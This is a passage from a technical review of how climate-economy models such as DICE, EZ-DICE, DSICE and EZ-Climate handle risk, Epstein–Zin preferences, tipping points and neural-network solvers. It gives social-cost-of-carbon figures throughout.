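| Uncertain steepness | 2.66% | 7.49% |

Uncertainty about the level slightly lowers the average loss, because the equation divides output by a number that rises with the coefficient, and each further increase in that number reduces output by less than the one before. In their simulations, it also lowers the carbon tax, though the change is barely visible with the spread that Nordhaus used. Uncertainty about the steepness raises the average loss, especially at high temperatures, and raises the tax substantially. The small reduction in average loss comes from the form of the equation, not from evidence about the climate. It would disappear in DICE-2023, where the loss is proportional to the coefficient.

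### Averaging runs is not deciding under risk

Nordhaus and others had usually studied uncertainty with Monte Carlo runs, drawing values for the uncertain parameters at random, solving DICE for each draw and averaging the resulting policies. Lemoine and Rudik (2017) point out in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* that only the modeller is uncertain in this exercise, because the planner in each run knows the true values before choosing anything. Averaging the planners' choices therefore does not show what someone who doesn't know the values should do.

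Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, compared the two approaches for uncertain damage. They found that averaging can get the sign of the effect wrong, so that uncertainty seems to justify more action when it justifies less, or the reverse. Averaging can also give contradictory results. Suppose the best control rate is 30 per cent when damage is known, and 15 or 43 per cent, with equal odds, when the modeller draws damage at random. The average rate is 29 per cent, which suggests cutting slightly less. But the cost of cuts is proportional to the control rate raised to the power 2.6, so average spending is 5.9 per cent of the cost of eliminating all emissions, compared with 4.4 per cent when damage is known. This suggests spending a third more.

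Lemoine and Rudik describe the contradiction in this form, with a lower rate and higher spending. In the abstract of the 2013 article, the rate is higher and the spending lower. For a given level of output, a cost curve that steepens can produce only the form Lemoine and Rudik describe.

Averages can also describe impossible outcomes. In Crost and Traeger's 2010 paper, the averaged path for the early part of the century is warmer than a path the planner could follow, yet has less damage. But the error can be small. When climate sensitivity is uncertain in that paper, the averaged carbon tax is surprisingly close to the correct one. Lemoine and Rudik still recommend Monte Carlo runs for showing which assumptions matter most.

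A modeller can instead look for the single path that gives the best expected welfare over all the draws. This accounts for risk, but it fixes the planner's choices in advance, so they cannot respond to news. A full solution with a Bellman equation lets them respond, but it is much harder to compute.

### One unknown, revealed in 2075

Ackerman and colleagues chose something in between. They kept all of DICE-2007 and allowed one unknown, climate sensitivity, with five possible values:

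| Climate sensitivity | 2.43 °C | 3.67 °C | 6.05 °C | 8.20 °C | 16.15 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 40% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

Until 2075 the planner knows only these odds and must follow one plan. The planner then learns the true value and follows the best plan for it. Ackerman and colleagues call the model EZ-DICE. They set γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, and chose ρ = 1.13 per cent so that the safe return is 2 per cent when growth is 1.3 per cent. The SCC below is for 2015, in 2010 dollars per tonne of CO2.

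| Run | SCC | Control rate in 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2007, sensitivity known to be 3 °C | $13 | 33% |
| DICE-2007 preferences, five sensitivities | $14 | 35% |
| Standard preferences with a 2% safe return, sensitivity known to be 3.55 °C | $59 | 72% |
| EZ-DICE (γ = 10, ψ = 1.5) | $57 | 67% |
| EZ-DICE with γ = 0 | $57 | 66% |
| EZ-DICE with γ = 20 | $58 | 69% |
| EZ-DICE with ψ = 2 | $72 | 73% |
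| EZ-DICE with a 1% safe return | $166 | 99.5% |

Epstein–Zin preferences raise the SCC to four times its level in standard DICE, but increasing risk aversion from zero to γ = 20 adds less than a dollar. Standard preferences give almost the same SCC as EZ-DICE if the discount rate is 2 per cent and climate sensitivity is fixed at its average, 3.55 °C. The higher SCC therefore comes from a lower discount rate.

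Ackerman and colleagues explain the tiny effect of γ by what happens after 2075. If the sensitivity turns out to be above 5.25 °C, the planner eliminates all emissions within a decade, which DICE allows at any time and at a known cost. In the model, a disastrous climate is therefore hardly worse than a bad one. The remaining difference comes mostly from damage before 2075, and the loss by that year ranges from 0.7 per cent of output with the lowest sensitivity to 3.1 per cent with the highest. They even chose 2075 because γ had its largest effect with that date in trial runs.

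Hogan and Wagner object to a shortcut in EZ-DICE, which calculates a certainty equivalent only once, in the first period, although the planner remains uncertain for seventy years. This fits poorly with Epstein–Zin preferences, under which the timing of news matters.

The 2 per cent discount rate also depends on EZ-DICE treating growth as certain, which leaves no basis in the model for adding a risk premium to the discount rate for emission cuts. The fourfold increase therefore assumes that cutting emissions is about as safe an investment as government bonds.

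### Uncertain growth

Jensen and Traeger made the opposite choice and left the climate certain while productivity growth varied at random. Their model is another yearly version of DICE-2007, with a simplified climate. The results for 2012, converted to dollars per tonne of CO2, are:

| ψ | Growth | SCC | Control rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Certain | $9.5 | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | Independent shocks, γ = 10 | $11.7 | 16% |
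| 0.5 | Partly persistent shocks, γ = 10 | $13.9 | 18% |
| 1.5 | Certain | $23.2 | 24% |
| 1.5 | Independent shocks, γ = 10 | $19.6 | 22% |

With γ = 2 and ψ = 0.5, as in DICE-2007, independent productivity shocks raise the control rate by less than one percentage point throughout the century. With γ = 10, they raise the SCC by 23 per cent at ψ = 0.5 and lower it by 15 per cent at ψ = 1.5, because the effect of growth risk changes sign near ψ = 1. Unlike in the models with an uncertain climate, γ matters here because a bad year lowers productivity permanently. Independent shocks with a standard deviation of 2.6 per cent a year accumulate to a standard deviation of about 26 per cent over a century.

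The effect of growth risk is roughly proportional to the variance of those shocks, so halving the shocks would reduce the effect to about a quarter. Jensen and Traeger also averaged five runs, each with a different growth rate known with certainty, as in a Monte Carlo study, and policy hardly changed. They had to use a smaller spread of growth rates for this, so the test does not measure exactly how much averaging misses.

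Even so, changing ψ affects the SCC more than any of the risks does. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the SCC from $9.5 to $23.2 even without uncertainty. Nordhaus had argued in 2007 that anyone who lowers φ, which equals 1/ψ in standard DICE, should raise ρ to keep the overall discount rate the same. Jensen and Traeger reply that this reasoning fails for Epstein–Zin preferences, because the old rate was too high for a safe investment and γ now explains why risky investments earn more. Their reply is convincing for the safe rate, but it does not settle how much of the risk premium belongs in the discount rate for emission cuts, which depends on the climate beta.

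The shocks also make the future carbon price uncertain, so even a planner who follows the best rule cannot know the 2100 tax in advance. In 1,000 simulated centuries with γ = 10 and ψ = 0.5, the SCC in 2100 averages about $68 and mostly lies between $44 and $109 (converted).

### Slow warming, and several risks at once

Hogan and Wagner returned to uncertain climate sensitivity, with DICE-2016 and the five values from EZ-DICE. They added a physical fact that economists had mostly ignored, that a more sensitive climate takes longer to warm fully. In their version, the time needed rises with the square of the sensitivity, so a world at 16.15 °C takes about 27 times as long as one at 3.1 °C. If CO2 doubled suddenly, even that world would stay below 4.5 °C for the first century. The planner learns the true sensitivity around 2060. The SCC for 2015, in 2010 dollars, is:

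| ψ | Warming | γ = 1.45 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | As in DICE-2016 | $30 | $31 | $31 | $33 |
| 0.69 | Slower at high sensitivity | $26 | $26 | $26 | $26 |
| 1.5 | As in DICE-2016 | $137 | $138 | $143 | $148 |
| 1.5 | Slower at high sensitivity | $114 | $114 | $115 | $115 |

Raising γ from 1.45 to 6 increases the SCC by at most about 10 per cent. The increase is almost zero when the hottest worlds warm slowly, because most of the harm in those worlds then arrives so late that discounting removes it. Hogan and Wagner conclude that ψ matters much more than γ. They did not try γ = 10, but these results give little reason to expect a different answer in this model.

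Part of the large effect of ψ comes from keeping ρ at 1.5 per cent, which lets the discount rate fall. If Hogan and Wagner had raised ρ to offset this, as Nordhaus recommends, much of the difference would have disappeared.

A later project by Rebonato, Dherminder Kainth, Lionel Melin and Dominic O'Kane combines several risks. Rebonato presented it in *Beyond DICE*, a talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto. Their approximation of the recursion can handle four random quantities over 100 five-year steps. The steepness of damage, productivity growth and the location of tipping points are uncertain, and the planner can pay to remove CO2 from the air. Their main case uses ψ = 1.45 and γ = 5. Rebonato attributes these values in his slides to Bansal and Yaron, whose best-known calibrations use ψ = 1.5 and γ of 7.5 or 10.

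With ρ at 1.5 per cent, as in DICE, the optimal emission cuts are much closer to those under Stern's discounting than to those in standard DICE. Rebonato attributes most of the change to ψ, and finds that the importance of γ depends on the value of ψ. Uncertainty about the steepness of damage always speeds up the cuts, whereas uncertainty about growth almost always slows them. Earlier models that tested one risk at a time found the same directions, so the direction of each effect does not seem to result from their simplifications.

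### When risk aversion matters

A higher γ makes a dollar more valuable in bad outcomes, so it can change the carbon price only if welfare differs a lot across the model's outcomes. The table applies γ = 10 to a bad outcome from each of four models. Every row except the last treats the loss as a lasting share of consumption.

| Model | Bad outcome | Chance | Value of a dollar there, relative to a normal outcome |
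|---|---|---|---|
| Ha-Duong and Treich | 40% of productivity lost at 2 °C | 5% | about 165 times |
| Jensen and Traeger | Productivity 23% lower after a century of poor growth | about 16% | about 13 times |
| Ackerman and colleagues | 3.1% of output lost in 2075 instead of 0.7% | 2% | about 1.3 times |
| Crost and Traeger | 5% of output lost for one year | varies | about 1.005 times |

These figures explain most of the disagreement. Ha-Duong and Treich used values of γ up to 4, not 10, but even at γ = 4 a dollar is worth nearly eight times as much after a 40 per cent loss. In the models by Ackerman and colleagues and by Crost and Traeger, no outcome is bad enough for γ to have much effect.

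The DICE-2007 damage function is part of the reason, because 10 °C of warming reduces output by only 22 per cent. In DICE-2007, people a century from now are about five times as rich as people today, so they would still be almost four times as rich after such a loss. When growth is uncertain, they may not be this rich. This gives γ more influence in Jensen and Traeger's model, though the direction of its effect still depends on ψ.

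The date when the planner learns the truth matters because the planner can then act on it. In EZ-DICE, the planner can respond to bad news in 2075 by ending emissions within a decade. Ackerman and colleagues attribute their finding that risk aversion is of secondary importance to this optimistic assumption. They argue that the finding would hold if the world could always prevent the worst outcomes with certainty, quickly and at limited cost. They doubt that it can, and they call for models in which emissions cuts may fail or take a long time to work.

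Risk aversion is nearly irrelevant to the carbon price in versions of DICE where damage stays modest and the planner can stop it in time. It matters when a loss is large and permanent, so later modellers added irreversible tipping points.

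## Solving the full stochastic model: DSICE, tipping points and newer methods

Studying large, permanent losses requires a model in which a tipping point can occur in any year and the planner can respond when it does. Solving such a model takes far more computing than solving standard DICE, and economists have disagreed about how much realism is computationally feasible.

### Too many situations

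The planner's rule has to cover every situation the world might reach, and the obvious way to store it is on a grid. With ten values for each state variable, the six variables of DICE-2016 would make a million combinations. DSICE, which extends DICE-2007, has nine state variables: capital, three stocks of carbon, two temperatures, productivity, the slow-moving part of productivity growth, and the state of the tipping point. Its grid would have a billion points. Because population and technology change every year, each of the model's 600 years would need its own grid, and the computer would have to search for the best consumption and emissions control rate at every point.

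Traeger argued in 2014 that each extra variable requires more computing time, a cruder approximation or a narrower range of uncertainty. Cai, Judd and Lontzek reply in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (2017) that this problem is "not a valid excuse for oversimplified modeling". They object in particular to models in which temperature responds immediately to emissions, because the real lag is decades long. Leaving out the lag makes damage occur earlier, which raises the SCC.

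### Working back from 2600

Cai and colleagues solve DSICE backwards, one year at a time, using the Bellman equation:

1. They start at the end. After 2600, they assume, growth stops, emissions are zero and people consume 78 per cent of output. This gives a value for every possible situation in the last year.
2. They move back one year and choose a sample of situations. Productivity can take 91 levels, its slow-moving part 19 and the tipping point 16, which makes 27,664 combinations. For each combination, they sample values of capital, carbon and temperature.
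3. For each sampled situation, the computer finds the consumption and control rate that give the best combination of this year's utility and the certainty equivalent of next year's value.
4. The computer fits a polynomial to the results, which gives the value of any situation between the samples.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier year until they reach 2005.

To find out what the rule implies, they then run the model forwards 10,000 times with random shocks.

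Cai and colleagues keep the problem manageable by limiting the total power of each polynomial term. With growth shocks, the powers of the six continuous variables in a term add up to at most eight, which gives 3,003 coefficients. Allowing each variable any power up to eight regardless of the others would give 531,441. With a tipping point but no growth shocks, a total power of four is enough and requires only 210 coefficients.

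In each model year, every sampled situation is a separate problem that depends only on next year's polynomials, so many processors can share the work. The largest case had 366 billion of these problems. Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, solved them in less than eight hours using 110,688 processor cores, an average of more than a hundred problems per core each second.

Choosing the range of each variable is harder, because a polynomial can be badly wrong outside the range used to fit it. Productivity shocks accumulate, so the range has to widen every year. By 2100, the largest capital stock in the range is more than 175 times the smallest.

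### Checking the answer

Cai and colleagues solved DSICE without shocks, using the ranges and polynomials of each main version, and compared the results with those of an ordinary optimisation. The error in the 2005 SCC was between 0.07 and 0.6 per cent, and the average error over the first century was at most about 1 per cent.

This test cannot catch mistakes in how the code handles risk aversion (γ), because γ has no effect when nothing is random. Two other checks help a little. The results for the first hundred years hardly changed with more productivity levels or with different assumptions about the world after 2600.

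The length of the time step can matter far more than these errors. Cai notes in a review that the ten-year steps of DICE-2007 raise the optimal carbon tax by up to about 50 per cent compared with yearly steps. Cai and colleagues point out that warming in Nordhaus's published code depends on emissions ten years in the future. They refitted the climate equations to yearly steps, so DSICE without risk does not exactly reproduce DICE-2007.

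### Growth shocks

Productivity in DSICE follows the pattern of Bansal and Yaron's finance model. It has an ordinary shock each year with a standard deviation of 3.5 per cent. It also has a slow-moving part, which keeps 77.5 per cent of its value from one year to the next and has its own shock of 0.8 per cent. This smaller shock eventually changes productivity by 0.8 / (1 − 0.775), or about 3.6 per cent, about the same as an ordinary shock.

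Cai and colleagues chose these numbers so that consumption in the model would behave like American consumption from 1930 to 2008. The standard deviation of yearly growth is 2.3 per cent in the model and 2.2 per cent in the data. The model matches persistence less well. The correlation between growth rates two years apart is typically 0.37 in the model and 0.17 in the data, although the data fall within the range of the simulations. Using American figures for the whole world probably also exaggerates the risk, because some booms and slumps in different countries cancel out.

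Cai and colleagues report the SCC per tonne of carbon. Converted to dollars per tonne of CO2, their SCC for 2005 with growth shocks and no tipping point is:

| ψ | No risk | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10 | $11 | $13 | $16 | $18 |
| 0.9 | $17 | $17 | $17 | $16 | $16 |
| 1.5 | $26 | $23 | $19 | $17 | $16 |
| 2 | $30 | $27 | $21 | $17 | $16 |

Higher risk aversion (γ) raises the SCC when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (ψ) is low and reduces it when ψ is high, as the theory of growth risk predicts. At γ = 10, however, ψ makes almost no difference. It also made little difference when Cai and colleagues set productivity growth to zero and removed all risk. The SCC was then $17 or $18 (converted) at every ψ from 0.5 to 2, because if people in the future are no richer, a planner's dislike of uneven consumption over time doesn't affect the SCC.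 This suggests that a planner with γ = 10 who faces these shocks sets the carbon price almost as if they expected no growth.

This finding depends on the size of the shocks. A planner who thought world growth was steadier than American growth would find ψ more important and growth risk less important.

In the 2017 paper, growth shocks lower the SCC at ψ = 1.5 by about a third, from $26 in the risk-free model to $17. The earlier draft, *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, lacks that risk-free case and instead compares the $17 with $10 from a risk-free model at ψ = 0.5. It therefore counts the effect of changing ψ as an effect of risk, and presents growth risk as raising the SCC by 65 per cent.

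### A tipping point that could come in any year

Cai and colleagues then remove the growth shocks and add one tipping point. As long as it has not happened, the chance that it happens in a given year is

1 − e^(−0.0035 × (T − 1)),

where T is warming in °C. The chance is zero at 1 °C or below, about 0.35 per cent a year at 2 °C and 0.7 per cent at 3 °C.

The hazard rate of 0.0035 is based on climate scientists' opinions, because nobody has measured it. They judged how likely eight parts of the climate system, including the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest, were to tip by 2100 at different levels of warming. The average chance across the eight is 50 per cent if the world warms by 4 °C over the century. If warming rises steadily, it averages 2 °C over the 100 years, so the yearly chances add up to 200 times the hazard rate. Setting the chance of no tipping, e^(−200 × hazard rate),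 to one half gives 0.0035.

Once tipping begins, the world loses output in five equal steps. The first comes immediately, and the last arrives after 50 years on average. The final loss is permanent and equally likely to be 2.3, 5 or 7.7 per cent of output. When tipping starts, the planner learns which it will be.

With ψ = 1.5 and γ = 10, this raises the 2005 SCC from $26 to $51 (converted), even though the optimal path has a 75 per cent chance of no tipping before 2150. Emission cuts are more than twice as large throughout this century, and warming peaks at around 2 °C.

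A rough calculation shows how such a modest risk can have this effect. If a tonne of CO2 warms the world by about 0.3 trillionths of a degree, as in DICE-2023, and each degree adds 0.0035 to the yearly chance of tipping, the tonne raises that chance by about one in a quadrillion. Tipping would cost 5 per cent of a world output of about $56 trillion, or $2.8 trillion a year, for ever. With ψ = 1.5, a pure rate of time preference (ρ) of 1.5 per cent and growth of 1.3 per cent, the discount rate is about 1.1 points above the growth rate. The permanent loss has a present value of 2.8 / 0.011, or about $255 trillion, so one year's added risk costs about 26 cents. The tonne adds to the risk every year, so dividing by 1.1 per cent again gives about $24.

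With ψ = 0.5, the discount rate is 2.8 points above growth, and the same steps give less than $4. The calculation leaves out the slow decay of CO2, the delay in the losses, population growth and risk aversion. Even so, its results are close to those in the 2015 draft, where the tipping point adds $21 at ψ = 1.5 and $3 at ψ = 0.5 when γ is only 0.5 (converted). ψ affects tipping risk even more than ordinary damage because the calculation divides twice by the gap between the discount rate and growth.

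At ψ = 1.5, raising γ from 0.5 to 10 adds only another $5. About four fifths of the tipping point's effect on the SCC therefore comes from the average loss it causes, which even a planner with little risk aversion would count.

Cai and colleagues emphasise insurance more than this suggests. For a world with no climate policy, they calculate the constant discount rate at which the present value of the expected extra damage from a tonne of emissions equals the SCC. It is 3.7 per cent without the tipping point and 2.4 per cent with it. They attribute the difference to demand for insurance and to the weak link between a permanent loss and short-run swings in consumption. But these runs have no growth shocks and so no such swings, and the small effect of γ suggests that insurance is only part of the explanation.

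After tipping begins, the SCC drops sharply, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it. This follows from having only one tipping point.

### Both risks together

| SCC per tonne of CO2 (converted) | No risk, ψ = 0.5 | No risk, ψ = 1.5 | Growth shocks | Tipping point | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $10 | $26 | $17 | $51 | $34 |
| Average in 2100 | $49 | $106 | $97 | $169 | $126 |
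| Exceeded in one run in ten, 2100 | | | $182 | $180 | $230 |

The last three columns use ψ = 1.5 and γ = 10. Raising ψ from DICE's 0.5 to 1.5 increases the SCC in the risk-free model from $10 to $26. Adding growth shocks reduces it to $17, and adding the tipping point then doubles it to $34, more than three times the risk-free value at DICE's ψ. At ψ = 1.5, these risks therefore raise the SCC only if the tipping point is included.

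When both risks are present, a higher γ can raise or lower the SCC. In the 2015 draft, with a known final loss of 5 per cent and ψ = 1.5, raising γ from 2 to 10 lowers the SCC from $42 to $32. With a higher hazard rate and an uncertain final loss that averages 10 per cent and arrives within about five years, the same change raises the SCC from $90 to $96. With ψ = 0.5, a higher γ raises the SCC in every case in the draft.

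### A carbon price nobody can know in advance

Standard DICE gives one carbon price for 2100. In DSICE with growth shocks alone, the 2100 price averages $97 but ranges from $18 to $349 in 98 per cent of simulated futures (converted). A tipping point widens this range to between $27 and $463. In the 2015 draft, growth in the SCC and growth in consumption have a correlation of 0.91. Favorable growth shocks make the world richer, which raises emissions and increases the output that warming can damage. Carbon prices set now for 2100 would therefore be too low in rich futures and too high in poor ones.

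In DSICE, the ratio of the SCC to world output varies, so the model doesn't support the simple remedy of tying the carbon price to a fixed share of output. With both risks, the SCC in 2100 ranges from about $29 to $59 per tonne for every $100 trillion of output, depending on what has happened by then. In a model by Golosov and colleagues, the ratio is constant, at about $22 per tonne for every $100 trillion.

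In about 7.5 per cent of these futures, the world has eliminated all the emissions it can by 2100. The SCC can then be much higher than any tax needed to stop emissions. DSICE has no technology for removing CO2 from the air, but the SCC in these futures measures the value of removing a tonne.

### How much depends on the assumed odds and losses

Cai and colleagues solved the model with tipping but no growth shocks for many combinations of assumptions they considered plausible. The table gives some of the results for ψ = 1.5, converted to dollars per tonne of CO2.

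| Hazard rate | Average final loss | Time until the full loss | SCC, γ = 2 | SCC, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tipping point | | | $26 | $26 |
| 0.0025 | 2.5% | 200 years | $30 | $31 |
| 0.0025 | 2.5% | 5 years | $35 | $36 |
| 0.0025 | 10% | 200 years | $47 | $53 |
| 0.0025 | 10% | 5 years | $75 | $95 |
| 0.0045 | 10% | 5 years | $99 | $114 |
| 0.0045 | 10%, but 2.3, 10 or 17.8% possible | 5 years | $102 | $126 |

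At γ = 10, the SCC in the last row is four times that in the second. Risk aversion has little effect unless the loss is large. With an average loss of 2.5 per cent, γ changes the SCC by a dollar or less, but in the last row it changes it by $24. Cai and colleagues find that the SCC rises linearly with the variance of the final loss, and more steeply when γ is higher. Research that narrowed the range of possible losses would therefore lower the SCC, even if the average loss stayed the same.

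The evidence for these inputs is thin. Earlier economic work suggested possible losses of 5 to 10 per cent of output (Stern's review), 5 to 25 per cent (Chris Hope) and up to 30 per cent (Nordhaus), so the main case of 5 per cent is at the low end. Using a single tipping point that takes 50 years is also a compromise, because climate scientists expect Arctic summer sea ice to disappear in about 10 years once it tips, but the ice sheets to take more than 300. The speed matters because slowing the loss from 5 years to 200 removes more than half of the tipping premium in the case with a 10 per cent loss and the lower hazard rate.

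### Thresholds, learning and chain reactions

Economists have modelled tipping points in other ways, and the choice of model affects what emission cuts can achieve. In a 2014 paper, Derek Lemoine and Traeger assume a fixed temperature threshold whose location nobody knows. If the world reaches 2 °C without tipping, the planner learns that the threshold is higher. Crossing it makes temperature more sensitive to CO2 or weakens the carbon sinks, and the planner then has to adapt. Lemoine and Traeger find that the possibility of crossing the threshold lowers peak warming on the optimal path by up to half a degree.

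In Lemoine and Traeger's model, a world that reaches 2 °C without tipping is safe as long as it stays there. In DSICE, the same world has a 30 per cent chance of tipping in each century, and the risk ends only if temperature falls back to 1 °C. Cai and colleagues object that a threshold model ignores the climate's inertia, because a slow process such as melting could tip long after temperature has stopped rising. But the learning in Lemoine and Traeger's model also seems realistic, because a planner who has seen the world survive several centuries at 2 °C has some reason to think 2 °C is safe. The planner in DSICE does not learn from such survival.

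Mariia Belaia, Michael Funke and Nicole Glanemann (2017) used Epstein–Zin preferences in a version of DICE that includes a physical model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Climate sensitivity is uncertain, and the planner learns its value in the second half of this century. Risk aversion hardly affects emission cuts before then. At the more likely sensitivities, a collapse would come so late that the planner can still prevent it after learning the value. At very high sensitivities, preventing it would cost more than the collapse would. Ackerman and colleagues had already found that the planner can wait in EZ-DICE, where emissions can be ended quickly after 2075. In DSICE, tipping can happen before the planner learns anything about the risk, which makes it dangerous to delay emission cuts.

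In variants of DSICE, the optimal carbon tax depends strongly on the assumptions about tipping and damage. In a 2015 study by Lontzek, Cai, Judd and Timothy Lenton, damage builds up continuously after tipping. Cautious assumptions raise today's optimal tax by about 50 per cent, and a fast, severe tipping event raises it by more than 200 per cent. Another 2015 study, led by Cai, added losses that markets don't price, such as damage to ecosystems. A risk of losing 5 per cent of these non-market goods, with a yearly chance of 5 per cent at 4 °C, raises the optimal tax by two thirds. That yearly chance is about five times the 1 per cent that DSICE's main case implies at 4 °C.

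The largest number comes from Cai, Lenton and Lontzek's 2016 study, which includes five tipping points: a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a more persistent El Niño. Each can make the others more or less likely. The SCC rises nearly eightfold, from $15 to $116 per tonne of CO2. Part of the increase comes from changing preferences to ψ = 1.5, which multiplies the SCC by about 2.5 in DSICE even without tipping points.

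In DSICE, with a single tipping point, the SCC falls once tipping starts, but with interacting tipping points it can jump upwards, because the first event makes the others more likely and gives the planner more to prevent. Cai notes that Nordhaus found in 2019 that the loss of the Greenland ice sheet adds little to the SCC. This agrees with the 2016 study's result when its tipping points don't affect one another, so the effect on the SCC depends on the strength of the assumed interactions as well as on the individual events.

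### Neural networks instead of polynomials

DSICE showed that economists can solve a stochastic version of DICE with a supercomputer. They still had to solve the model again for each new set of parameters, and the 2015 draft covers 2,430 combinations for the tipping point alone. Cai and Lontzek's published 2019 article, also called *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, relies on large-scale computing too. Newer methods use neural networks, which are flexible formulas with many adjustable numbers, and aim to cover more state variables and parameter values with less computation.

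Simon Scheidegger of the University of Lausanne explains one of these methods, called deep equilibrium nets, in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*. The computer doesn't search for the best choice at each point, as it does in DSICE. It looks for a rule that satisfies the equations that any optimal rule must satisfy. For DICE, one such equation requires a dollar saved to be worth as much as a dollar consumed, and another requires the cost of cutting the last tonne to match the harm it would do. The training goes as follows:

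- The network takes a situation as input and gives the planner's choices as output. At first the choices are bad.
- The computer calculates by how much these choices violate the equations. If the network chooses a consumption of 100 where the equations call for 98, the error is about 2 per cent.
- The computer adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the average squared error over many situations.
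- The computer simulates the economy with the improved rule, collects new situations and repeats the process.

The method needs no solved examples to learn from. The network trains on situations that the simulated economy reaches, which avoids unnecessary computation on combinations that never occur, such as a huge capital stock in a world with hardly any past emissions.

The method needs some changes to solve DICE. In many economic models the same rule applies at every date, so a long simulation can supply all the training data. In DICE, population, productivity and the price of clean technology change over time, so time has to be one of the inputs. With Epstein–Zin preferences, the stochastic discount factor also contains next period's welfare, so the computer has to approximate welfare as well as the planner's choices.

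Aleksandra Friedl, Felix Kübler, Scheidegger and Takafumi Usui (2023) apply this approach to a stochastic version of DICE in *Deep Uncertainty Quantification*. They treat uncertain parameters as extra state variables, so a single round of training covers a range of parameter values. They then fit a fast approximation to the results to measure how much each parameter contributes to the uncertainty in the SCC. This is particularly useful for Epstein–Zin models because economists disagree so much about γ and ψ.

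Scheidegger's book also covers Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates its own margin of error. Researchers have combined them with a technique for finding the few combinations of variables that matter most, and solved economic growth models with up to 500 continuous state variables. Climate-economy models have far fewer variables, but their slow, permanent changes make them hard to solve for other reasons.

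Researchers check these methods differently from DSICE. The book first tests deep equilibrium nets on problems with exact solutions, including a simple growth model by William Brock and Leonard Mirman and an economy with six overlapping generations. For larger models, researchers usually report how far the final rule violates the equations. Small violations are reassuring, but an average error of 0.1 per cent in the equations can mean a larger error in the SCC, which adds up effects over centuries.

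High risk aversion makes this worse. With γ = 10, a planner values a dollar about a thousand times as highly if consumption has permanently halved, compared with 2.7 times at DICE-2016's value of 1.45. Futures that bad are rare, so few simulated paths reach them and errors there barely affect the average error. But those futures can account for much of the SCC, so a solver can have a small average error and still be wrong about the futures that matter most to an Epstein–Zin planner.

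Arandjelović and colleagues use deep least-squares Monte Carlo, a method that finance researchers developed for valuing options. The method first simulates many random paths of the economy and climate, with a variety of choices along the way. It then works backwards, as in DSICE, but uses a neural network instead of polynomials to estimate the value of what comes next from the current situation and choice. It needs no grid, so another random variable adds relatively little computation. They demonstrate it on a version of DICE-2016 with the five main uncertainties that climate economists discuss.

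Under standard expected utility, a forward simulation of this method's estimated rule provides a test, because the average welfare the rule achieves is a lower bound on the true optimum, apart from sampling error. The test is harder to run with Epstein–Zin preferences, because welfare is no longer a simple average over paths and requires calculating a certainty equivalent at every date along each path. A more demanding test would be to solve DSICE's main case, with its growth shocks, tipping point and γ of 10, by one of the newer methods and compare the result with $34.

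## Carbon as a risky asset: EZ-Climate and its successors

DSICE needs a supercomputer because it keeps DICE's capital stock and its carbon and temperature equations, and uses a yearly time step. EZ-Climate, the simpler model in *Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019), keeps Epstein–Zin preferences, drops most of the rest of DICE and treats CO2 in the air as a financial asset that produces losses. It runs on an ordinary computer in minutes. Its carbon price starts high and later falls, whereas the optimal price in DICE starts low and rises.

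### A tree with 63 decisions

EZ-Climate uses a binomial tree, a method from finance for pricing options. The planner chooses an emissions control rate in 2015, 2030, 2060, 2100, 2200 and 2300, and keeps each rate until the next date. Between dates, the planner gets good or bad news, with equal odds, about the climate's "fragility", meaning how much harm a given amount of greenhouse gas does. The number of possible situations therefore doubles at each date, from one in 2015 to 32 in 2300, which makes 63 decisions in all.

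Fragility depends only on how many of the five pieces of news were bad, so there are six possible final states. The worst has a 1 in 32 probability. Until 2300 the planner knows only the odds of each final state, and the damage at each date is an average over the final states still possible.

The order of the news affects the outcome because the planner can act on early warnings. A longer working paper by Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2017), *Applying Asset Pricing Theory to Calibrate the Price of Climate Risk*, compares two paths with one piece of bad news and four of good news:

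| | Bad news comes first | Bad news comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Average control rate up to 2300 | 104% | 52% |
| Greenhouse gas concentration | about 300 ppm | over 800 ppm |
| Consumption lost to damage | 1.4% | 5.5% |

The economy in EZ-Climate has no capital. Consumption before damage and emission cuts grows by 1.5 per cent a year whatever the planner does, so cutting emissions is the only way to make later generations better off:

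consumption = consumption without warming or policy × (1 − share spent on cuts) × (1 − share lost to damage).

Ordinary damage is modest, about 1.7 per cent of consumption at 3 °C for an average draw. Daniel and colleagues add a tipping point whose chance over any 30 years is (T/6)², where T is warming in °C. That chance is 11 per cent at 2 °C (almost the same as in DSICE), 25 per cent at 3 °C and 100 per cent at 6 °C. Once the world tips, it permanently loses a random share of consumption, and the chance that this share exceeds D is (1 − D)^18. The average loss is about 5 per cent, with a 15 per cent chance of losing more than a tenth and a 2 per cent chance of losing more than a fifth. Daniel and colleagues admit they chose these numbers ad hoc.

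For the cost of cutting emissions, they fitted a curve to estimates by the consulting firm McKinsey. The carbon price needed to reach a control rate of μ in 2015 is

price = $314 × μ^2.413.

Eliminating all emissions at once would cost about 15 per cent of consumption. This share falls by 1.5 per cent a year as technology improves, and in the 2019 version it falls faster the more the world has already cut emissions.

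### Today's price, and what γ and ψ do to it

The main case uses γ = 7, ψ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5 per cent. Daniel and colleagues set ψ below the 1.5 common in finance partly because climate damage is the only risk to consumption in their model. They report that these values imply a safe return of about 3.1 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent under the simple Ramsey rule.

In the working paper, the optimal price for 2015 is about $125 per tonne of CO2, which corresponds on the cost curve to an immediate 68 per cent cut in emissions. The estimate is sensitive to the climate equations. A 2016 version gave $40, and the price rose above $100 when Daniel and colleagues added carbon-cycle feedbacks and let trapped heat accumulate. Even without extreme risks, the price does not fall below $60.

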